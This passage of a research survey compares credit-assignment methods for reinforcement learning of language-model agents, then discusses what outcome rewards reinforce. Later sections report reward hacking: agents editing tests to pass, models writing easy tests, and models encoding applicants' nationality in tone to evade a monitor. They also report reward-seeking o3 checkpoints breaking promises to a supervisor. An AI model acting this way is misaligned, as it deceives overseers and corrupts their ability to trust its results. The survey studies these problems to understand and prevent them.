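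The main obstacle to learning can also change with task length and model size. If a small model avoids a fatal mistake on 97% of turns, it completes 54% of 20-turn tasks but only 5% of 100-turn tasks. At 100 turns, most groups of eight attempts contain no success, and dividing credit more finely among failures can't fix that unless the method has another source of feedback. A larger model that avoids fatal mistakes on 99% of turns still completes 37% of the 100-turn tasks.

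Short training runs are another limitation. SAO and the modified GRPO performed about equally for the first 400 steps, and their results differed only after that. Jung and colleagues trained for just 100 steps.

### More attempts or more restarts

Zhang asks whether a fixed compute budget is better spent on more attempts with uniform credit or on fewer attempts with finer credit. No paper in the survey answers this systematically. Zhang conjectures that finer credit becomes the better choice as trajectories get longer.

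An example suggests the opposite for restarts at every turn. Suppose a task has 20 turns, each with a choice between two equally likely options. All the choices matter equally, and the model succeeds half the time. One attempt with uniform credit takes 20 turns and estimates each choice's credit with a variance of about 0.25.

Suppose the software also runs one continuation from the start of every turn, as VinePPO would with $K=1$. The continuations add 20 + 19 + … + 1 = 210 turns, so the attempt requires 11.5 times as many turns. Each choice's credit is the difference between two individual results, and the variance of that difference also averages 0.25. Using the same number of turns for 11.5 full attempts would reduce the variance to about 0.02.

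Running more continuations from each turn doesn't help, because it reduces the noise only in proportion to the compute used. With 100 turns, the compute ratio rises from 11.5 to 51.5. Full attempts are more efficient here because each gives evidence about every choice in it, while a continuation measures the value at only one point.

Restarts do better when the result is settled early, because later steps then get exactly zero credit. They can also be better for a choice that comes late or arises rarely. Suppose a choice arises in a fraction $q$ of attempts, with a fraction $f$ of the attempt still to come. Running $K$ continuations from each side of it costs as much as $2Kf$ full attempts, which would contain the choice only $2Kfq$ times on average. If the chance of success is about half on both sides, the restarts give the more accurate estimate when

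$$\frac{0.5}{K}<\frac{0.25}{2Kfq},\qquad\text{that is, when } fq<\tfrac14$$

When a choice comes halfway through a task and arises in one attempt in 20, restarts are ten times as efficient, but the software must be able to identify where to restart.

Jung and colleagues use a language model as a judge to find such places. Their method, PROVER, shows the judge one successful attempt and several failures at the same task, and the judge selects up to four consecutive turns that may explain the difference. PROVER then restores the environment to its state before and after those turns and runs eight continuations from each point. If the success rate is higher after the turns than before, PROVER adds the increase to the turns' GRPO advantage.

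The researchers also gave GRPO as many extra attempts as PROVER used for its restarts. These are the average scores on ALFWorld, WebShop and a question-answering task that requires search:

| Method | Qwen3.5-2B | Qwen3.5-4B |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 54.1 | 60.1 |
| GRPO with extra attempts | 53.6 | 59.8 |
| SPO-chain, restarts at fixed boundaries | 50.5 | 60.6 |
| SPO-tree, branches at fixed points | 42.4 | 60.4 |
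| CriticSearch, credit directly from a judge | 54.3 | 62.3 |
| PROVER | 59.4 | 64.4 |

When PROVER restarted around randomly chosen turns instead, the 4B model averaged 59.7%, no better than GRPO. Where PROVER restarts therefore seems to matter more than restarting itself.

With its restarts, PROVER generated only 2.4% to 16.8% more tokens than GRPO on the 4B model. But restoring environments and querying the judge also take time, and a training step on the search task took 62% longer. The control matched the number of extra attempts but not this additional time. On WebShop, the 2B model scored 3.5 points lower with extra GRPO attempts than without them. Extra data shouldn't hurt, so differences of that size may be due to chance. The error bars come from evaluating each trained model three times, so they don't include variation between training runs.

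PROVER's credit is also biased, because it never lowers an advantage. If the model succeeds half the time both before and after a useless segment, the segment will still appear helpful in about 40% of tests. Its average bonus will be about +0.1.

Generating attempts is usually the slowest part of agent training. In one experiment with Qwen3-8B on SWE-bench, *PEARL* (2026) found that generation took 81.8% of the total time, even with four times as many GPUs as the training stage. Doubling the number of generated tokens could therefore add about 80% to the total time, while doubling all the other work would add less than 20%. This favours critics over frequent restarts, although a critic also makes each training step longer.

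The most closely matched comparisons give different answers:

| Study | Held equal | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Singh and colleagues, mathematics | Generated tokens | GRPO beat frequent restarts by 14.3 points |
| Wei and colleagues, terminal agents | Performance reached | PPO took 91 GPU-hours and GRPO 342, at different batch sizes |
| Wei and colleagues, larger batches | Batch size, with equal performance | GRPO used 18–29% less computation than PPO |
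| Jung and colleagues, short agent tasks | Number of extra attempts | Targeted restarts beat GRPO by 4.6–5.8 points |
| Hou and colleagues, software repair | Attempts per update | SAO beat GRPO by 2.8 points |

Finer credit works best here when it requires little extra generation, either through a critic or through a few well-chosen restarts. This makes Zhang's conjecture more plausible for critics than for restarts at every turn, because a critic's compute grows roughly in proportion to length, while the noise it could remove also grows.

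The last row doesn't count the critic's computation. SAO's batches also covered more problems, at least in the mathematics experiments, where each batch of 128 attempts covered 128 problems under SAO but only 16 under GRPO. That variety could account for some of SAO's gain.

### What developers say they use

Some developers have published enough detail to compare their choices:

| Model | Algorithm | Unit of credit | Critic or step rewards | Stated reason |
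|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, reasoning | GRPO | Whole response | Neither | PPO needs more tuning and a second large network, and models exploit step rewards |
| Amazon's search agent | GRPO without division by the standard deviation | Whole attempt | Neither | Dividing exaggerated inconsistent grades from the judge |
| GLM-5.2, agents | SAO, a form of PPO | Token | Critic | Training can use each attempt as soon as it finishes |

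Amazon's stated reason concerns how it scales rewards, so it doesn't explain why the company uses uniform credit.

The GLM models have moved towards finer credit. According to *GLM-5*, the agents in GLM-4.5 learned from self-distillation and outcome supervision, while GLM-5 introduced asynchronous training, in which the model keeps learning while other attempts are still running. Hou and colleagues report that the 750-billion-parameter GLM-5.2 used SAO for agent training.

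The main reasons given for SAO have more to do with how attempts are collected than with which decisions deserve credit. GRPO can't use a group until its slowest attempt finishes, by which time the model has changed and the data is out of date. If 2% of attempts take longer than an hour, as in Reflection's training run, about 15% of groups of eight have to wait at least that long. Some environments also allow only one attempt per task, which rules out a group baseline. *Top Agentic Performance, Low Cost*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, adds that the GLM-5.2 team split long attempts into pieces that were hard to average as a group.

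Training on single attempts doesn't always require a critic. *FlashREINFORCE* (2026) proposes an asynchronous method without one, while *Li2SAO* (2026) combines a critic with group comparisons.

In Hou and colleagues' experiments, handling outdated data mattered more than the critic. On four mathematics benchmarks with access to Python, plain GRPO collapsed after about 160 steps. Ignoring tokens whose probability had changed too much since the model generated them prevented the collapse and raised scores by 8 to 16 points. Switching from this improved GRPO to SAO, which uses a critic, added about 4 more points.

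SAO also relies on its critic less than its token-level design suggests, because it uses the same length-dependent $\lambda$ as Shen and colleagues, which keeps a large direct weight on the final reward. The only comparison between SAO and GRPO used the 30-billion-parameter model, so SAO's use in GLM-5.2 shows that it works at GLM-5.2's scale, but not that it beats GRPO at that scale.

Some developers don't disclose their algorithm, their unit of credit or whether they use a critic. They may have found a better approach to credit assignment and kept it private for commercial reasons, so we can't tell from the published recipes what the best closed models use.

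### Why uniform credit works as well as it does

One explanation is that pretrained models already have most of the abilities they need. Hou and colleagues' model scored 80.4% on AIME 2025 before reinforcement learning, so training mainly had to make its better behaviors more frequent. Most tokens in the Qwen3 solutions described earlier were also nearly certain, which limits the noise from irrelevant choices.

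If strong pretraining explains the success of uniform credit, finer credit should help weaker models more. PROVER beat GRPO by 5.4 points with the 2B model and by 4.3 with the 4B model. On BrowseComp-Plus, Yin and colleagues report beating the strongest baseline by 8.5 points with an 8B model and by 5.6 with a 32B model. Both results fit the prediction, but two model sizes per study are too few to establish a trend.

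Choosing tasks of suitable difficulty also helps, because pass-or-fail rewards are most informative when the model succeeds about half the time. In experiments by Shen and colleagues, task selection accounted for more than a third of their method's lead over GRPO on the 35-billion-parameter model. But it helps methods with finer credit too, so it can't explain why uniform credit is competitive with them.

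Some of GRPO's success comes from its baseline. Hou and colleagues also trained a version of their single-attempt method with no critic, using the average of the last eight rewards for each prompt as the baseline. It scored 79.8% on AIME 2025, slightly below the model before reinforcement learning, while the improved GRPO scored 93.5%. Both methods give every token in an attempt the same credit. GRPO may do better because the attempts in its group come from nearly the same version of the model, while the eight stored rewards can come from much older versions.

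Large batches are the explanation with the most direct evidence, since GRPO usually caught up with PPO as batches grew in experiments by Wei and colleagues. In the earlier example with 100 equally important decisions, a batch of 128 makes the signal slightly larger than the noise at each decision, and training continues for hundreds of batches. If this is the main explanation, finer credit should help most where attempts are too slow or expensive to collect in large numbers.

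## What uniform credit reinforces besides the right decision

When a coding agent succeeds after 60 turns, GRPO raises the probability of everything it wrote, including a wrong guess that happened not to matter, a file it opened for no reason, and perhaps an edit that made the tests pass without fixing the bug. Averaging over many attempts removes some of this reinforcement. Exact credit assignment would also reinforce whatever remains, because it gives the same gradient on average as uniform credit.

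### Errors, habits and exploits

A mistake that lowers the chance of success has a negative advantage, so training discourages it on average, even though uniform credit reinforces it whenever the answer is correct.

The rewards and penalties for opening an irrelevant file cancel on average, as they did for the formatting choice. They don't cancel exactly in a finite amount of training, so the model can pick up a pointless habit by chance, and without a KL penalty nothing counteracts it. Exact credit would prevent this drift, but it wouldn't remove a needless action the model already takes, because that action would get zero credit rather than a penalty.

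A habit can also spread because it accompanies a good decision. In the earlier two-method example, suppose an unjustified claim of certainty appears in 90% of the solutions that use method A and 10% of those that use method B, and has no effect on the grade. While the model uses each method equally often, half of its solutions contain the claim. After training raises A's share to 90%, the claim appears in 82% of solutions, even though the claim itself received no credit.

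Exploiting the grader is different again, because it earns its credit. Suppose an agent fixes a bug in half of its honest attempts, and in 2% of attempts it edits the tests so that they always pass. Its average recorded reward is 0.51, so editing the tests has an advantage of +0.49. If we write the recorded reward as true success plus grading error, the advantage splits in the same way:

$$A^{\text{recorded}}=A^{\text{task}}+A^{\text{error}}$$

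Here the two parts are −0.49 and +0.98. The training algorithm receives only the recorded reward, so no method of dividing that reward among decisions can separate the two parts. Exact credit would put the whole +0.49 on the decision to edit the tests, so the model would probably learn the exploit sooner than it does under uniform credit.

| Part of a successful attempt | True advantage | Effect of training on average | What exact credit would change |
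|---|---|---|---|
| Error that lowers the chance of success | Negative | Becomes rarer | Becomes rarer sooner |
| Action with no effect | Zero | None, apart from random drift | Stops the drift |
| Habit that accompanies a good decision | Zero | Spreads with the decision | Nothing |
| Exploit of the grader | Positive | Becomes more common | Probably spreads sooner |

### Traits that spread without being rewarded

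Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, give an exact formula for how a trait spreads. Let $s$ measure how strongly a response shows the trait, and let $\omega$ be the response's probability after a training update divided by its probability before. If the update doesn't change how a given response scores, the average level of the trait changes by

$$\Delta T=\mathrm{Cov}(\omega,s)$$

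This is the Price equation from evolutionary biology, which describes how natural selection changes the average of a trait. In the example of the unjustified claim, $\omega$ is 1.8 for solutions that use A and 0.2 for those that use B. The covariance is 0.32, which matches the rise from 50% to 82%.

Soubki and colleagues first tested the formula in a simulation with 512 prompts and 16 possible actions for each. A hidden quality determined how likely an action was to earn a reward. The trait did not affect the reward but was correlated with quality, and it became more common when that correlation was positive and rarer when the correlation was negative. The policy made only one decision per prompt, so credit could not go to the wrong decision, and assigning credit more finely could not have stopped the trait from spreading.

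They then trained Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct on multiple-choice arithmetic in which the prompt suggested an answer. The reward depended only on whether the model's answer was correct. The suggestion was right between 10% and 90% of the time, depending on the run. When it was right at least half the time, the trained models followed almost every wrong suggestion in a separate test. When it was right 10% or 25% of the time, or when training included no suggestions, changing the suggestion had almost no effect on the trained model's answers.

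Soubki and colleagues call this hitchhiking because the reward isn't defined in terms of the suggestion. But following the suggestion probably helped the models get reward. With four options, a suggestion that is right half the time is twice as accurate as a guess, so a model that is weak at arithmetic gets more reward by following it. When suggestions were right only 25% of the time, no better than guessing, the models didn't learn to follow them. The behaviour is harmful only because the suggestions in the test were always wrong.

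The formula predicted the final change in each condition to within 0.033. This checks the sampling more than a theory, since $\omega$ comes from comparing the model before and after each update. The researchers say the equation accounts for changes between checkpoints but doesn't forecast them. They suggest subtracting a penalty for an unwanted trait from the reward, which would change the trait's advantage directly but requires a reliable way to detect the trait.

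### Right answers from flawed reasoning

An outcome reward can't detect flawed reasoning when the final answer is right. *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022) measures errors in the reasoning separately from errors in the final answer. Outcome feedback produced right answers with few labels. Feedback on the steps, or an approximation of it, helped produce sound reasoning as well. Uesato and colleagues recommend outcome feedback where a reliable and complete check exists, and process feedback elsewhere. They mention education as a field where the steps themselves may matter.

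The advantage explains this result. A flaw in the reasoning that lowers the chance of a right answer gets negative credit, so outcome training improves the reasoning even though no one grades it. If a flaw doesn't lower that chance, its advantage is zero, and neither uniform nor exact credit removes it.

How much rewarding right answers improves a model's reasoning depends on how often flawed reasoning reaches them. Suppose half of a model's solutions are sound and 90% of those end in the right answer. If the flawed ones do no better than guessing among four options, 78% of the right answers come from sound reasoning. On AIME problems, whose answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, the share would be 99.9%. But flawed reasoning often does much better than guessing. A model that checks a few small cases and assumes the pattern continues might be right 80% of the time. Only 53% of its right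 answers would then come from sound reasoning, and rewarding the answer would barely favour sound reasoning over flawed reasoning.

Experiments described earlier fit both sides of this calculation. DeepSeek-R1-Zero became far more accurate on AIME when trained with rewards for final answers alone. Its reasoning must have become more effective, because lucky guesses can't explain that gain, but some of the steps may still be unsound. In RAGEN's box-pushing puzzle, where a short sequence of moves can succeed by luck, some attempts with incoherent reasoning earned high rewards.

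Step labels add information that the final reward lacks, so they can penalise harmless flaws. The model can also exploit the judge that assigns the labels, as the PURE experiments showed.

### Stopping credit at the end of each step

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, propose withholding credit that a step has earned. Their method, Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval, is meant for exploits that take several steps, such as weakening a test in one turn and passing it in the next. Ordinary reinforcement learning credits step $i$ with its own reward and all later rewards. MONA uses only

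$$r^I_i+r^A_i$$

where $r^I_i$ is the immediate reward and $r^A_i$ is an overseer's judgement of how useful the step will be later. The overseer makes this judgement without observing what actually follows. The agent can still learn to plan ahead, but only through steps whose value the overseer can recognise in advance.

The researchers tested MONA in two tasks with Gemini 1.5 Flash, a Google language model. In one, the model wrote tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. A second model scored the tests for correctness but not for how much of the problem they covered. With ordinary reinforcement learning, the model learned to write simple tests that were easy to pass. It earned a high recorded reward, but its code did badly on a separate set of good tests. With MONA, the recorded reward was lower and the code was better. The two methods used the same rewards and differed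 only in whether the reward for the code counted towards the tests. The researchers had prompted the model to program badly so that training had room to improve it, and they think this prompt may have affected what the model explored.

To see how credit produces this difference, suppose simple and thorough tests both earn 0.09 for correctness, and the code then earns 0.95 on simple tests and 0.50 on thorough ones. Ordinary training credits simple tests with a total of 1.04 and thorough tests with 0.59, so it favours simple tests. An accurate critic would favour them for the same reason. MONA credits both with 0.09, so it doesn't discourage simple tests but gives the model no reason to prefer them.

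In the other task, the model rewrote a loan application, then approved or rejected the loan using only the rewritten version. A monitor penalised any mention of the applicant's nationality in the rewrite. The researchers built the data so that the right decision always matched nationality but matched the applicant's cash flow only 70% of the time. Ordinary training taught the model to signal nationality through the tone of its rewrites. For two applicants with identical finances, it wrote that the Welsh one had a "very low debt-to-income ratio" but warned that the English one had very little disposable income. The model scored higher than it could have without nationality information, and swapping the nationalities sharply lowered its reward. With MONA, it scored about as high as it could without that information, and swapping the nationalities made no difference.

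The monitor may not have caused the model to hide what it was doing. In one run, the researchers accidentally reversed the monitor's reward, so that it rewarded the model for mentioning nationality, and the model still encoded nationality in its tone. They suspect that the model already tended not to mention nationality before training.

Farquhar and colleagues also tried a more accurate kind of approval. They let a frozen copy of the model finish the task after each rewrite and scored the rewrite by the result. The model learned to encode nationality again, because the frozen copy responded to the tone. Math-Shepherd and VinePPO score steps in a similar way, by sampling what happens next. The accuracy that makes such estimates useful for credit assignment also means that a step can get credit for an exploit it sets up.

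### What MONA costs

An agent trained with MONA can't learn a good strategy whose value the overseer doesn't recognise. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of a move by the Go program AlphaGo that looked like a blunder to experts until the game was over. They prove that if the approval matched how well an expert would do after each step, the agent would do at least as well as the expert. If it matched how well the best possible policy would do, the agent would lose no performance. A real overseer's predictions won't be that accurate.

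The paper's third test environment shows how poor predictions hurt performance. An agent in a small grid has to push one box into a hole, but it can get more reward by blocking a camera with one box and then pushing both into the hole. An agent that optimised only one step ahead never learned to block the camera, while one that optimised far enough ahead did. With noisier approval, the agent had to optimise further ahead to complete the task well. An intermediate number of steps could still avoid the exploit, but choosing that number in practice would require knowing how many steps the exploit takes.

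The two language-model tasks are a poor measure of what MONA loses by discarding credit, because the final reward in each was designed to be misleading. On a task with a reliable check, such as a competition problem with a known answer, the discarded credit would mostly be useful. Applying MONA to a 60-turn software repair would also require 60 approval judgements instead of one test run.

MONA also doesn't prevent exploits that fit within one step. In the programming task, the model could still write code that recognised each test input and returned the expected output. Training can also reward the agent for misleading whoever gives the approval. Farquhar and colleagues propose MONA for future systems whose plans people can't evaluate. They consider it unnecessary for current systems, where they would rather monitor for exploits and fix the reward.

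### Models that side with the grader

Exploits like these are specific to one task, but a model could also learn to work out what its grader rewards and do that, which researchers call reward-seeking. If the grader rewards exactly what the developers want, a model that aims for reward and one that aims to do what its developers want will behave identically and earn identical rewards. No credit-assignment method can then favour the one that developers want.

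Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, tell the two apart by changing what a model believes. They fine-tune one copy on thousands of invented documents in which the grader rewards finishing the task at any cost, while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty. A second copy learns the reverse. They use documents instead of stating the preferences in the prompt because a model may recognise such a prompt as a test. Both copies then get a task in which they must promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, but can finish only by using it.

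The researchers applied this to checkpoints from a training run of OpenAI's o3 that included no safety training. The table shows how often each copy broke its promise:

| Checkpoint | Believes the grader rewards completion | Believes the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in reinforcement learning | 40% | 24% |
| Late in reinforcement learning | 87% | 9% |

The effect of the belief grew from 16 to 78 percentage points. A second test, about falsifying reports, showed a similar pattern. The researchers also implanted beliefs about harmless coding style choices, such as single or double quotation marks, at four checkpoints. Averaged over 14 sets of tasks, the models increasingly sided with the grader against users, OpenAI's leadership and a fictional European law. Their choices in conflicts that didn't involve the grader changed much less, so the later models weren't simply more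 responsive to the documents. The trend was clear on two of the four main sets of tasks and mixed on the other two.

Training on exploitable tasks also made models more responsive to beliefs about the grader. Redwood Research, a safety organisation, had trained two models on coding tasks that they learned to exploit by editing the tests. On one choice of coding style, this training raised the average shift caused by beliefs about the grader from 33 points to 86 for gpt-oss-120b, and from 2 to 15 for Kimi K2.5.

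Højmark and colleagues note that their evidence for a rise during ordinary training comes from a single run of one model family. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) reports an unsuccessful attempt to replicate the effect on Olmo 3, an open model with published checkpoints from before and after reinforcement learning. The two models differ in too many ways to say why the results differ. Olmo 3's training may not have rewarded attention to the grader, or the implanted beliefs may not have influenced its behaviour enough to measure.

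None of these experiments compares methods of credit assignment, so they don't show that uniform credit causes reward-seeking. If thinking about the grader raises the recorded reward, exact credit would reinforce it too. If it merely appears in successful attempts, the averaging argument applies, and such thinking should spread only by chance or alongside something useful.

### Why varied training might favour reward-seeking

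*Physics of RL*, an online essay, uses a mathematical model to ask when reward-seeking would win out over skills specific to each task. A simplified version starts with a model that thinks about its grader with probability $p$, succeeds with probability $q_g$ when it does, and succeeds with probability $q_o$ otherwise. The policy gradient for the log odds of thinking about the grader is then

$$p(1-p)(q_g-q_o)$$

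If $p$ is 0.01 and thinking about the grader raises the success rate from 0.5 to 0.6, the gradient is only about 0.001. But if the same habit helps in 100 environments, and training in each one reinforces it in all of them, the combined gradient is about 0.1. A trick that works in only one environment is reinforced only there. *Physics of RL* therefore predicts that more varied training makes reward-seeking more likely, provided that it helps on average and transfers between environments at least as well as the specific skills do. Better credit assignment within each attempt wouldn't necessarily change this, because the effect depends on how learning transfers between tasks. The essay acknowledges that several of its assumptions are unrealistic, including that getting better at a task while thinking about the grader doesn't improve performance when not thinking about it, and vice versa.

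Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), written with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, turns such arguments into measurable quantities. Van der Weij and colleagues' framework, Trait Selection Decomposition, describes which training pressures make a trait more or less common. They tested it on several training pipelines and models.

The factor $p(1-p)$ also makes an exploit's growth depend on how often the model tries it at the start. An exploit that a model tries in 10% of attempts gets a push about nine times as strong as one it tries in 1%, even if both have the same effect on the reward. Geodesic's *toy models of initialisation effects on rl dynamics* describes similar "rich-get-richer dynamics", in which the habits a model has before reinforcement learning influence which ones grow. Developers can therefore make an exploit less likely to spread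 by making it rarer before reinforcement learning starts, without changing how they assign credit.
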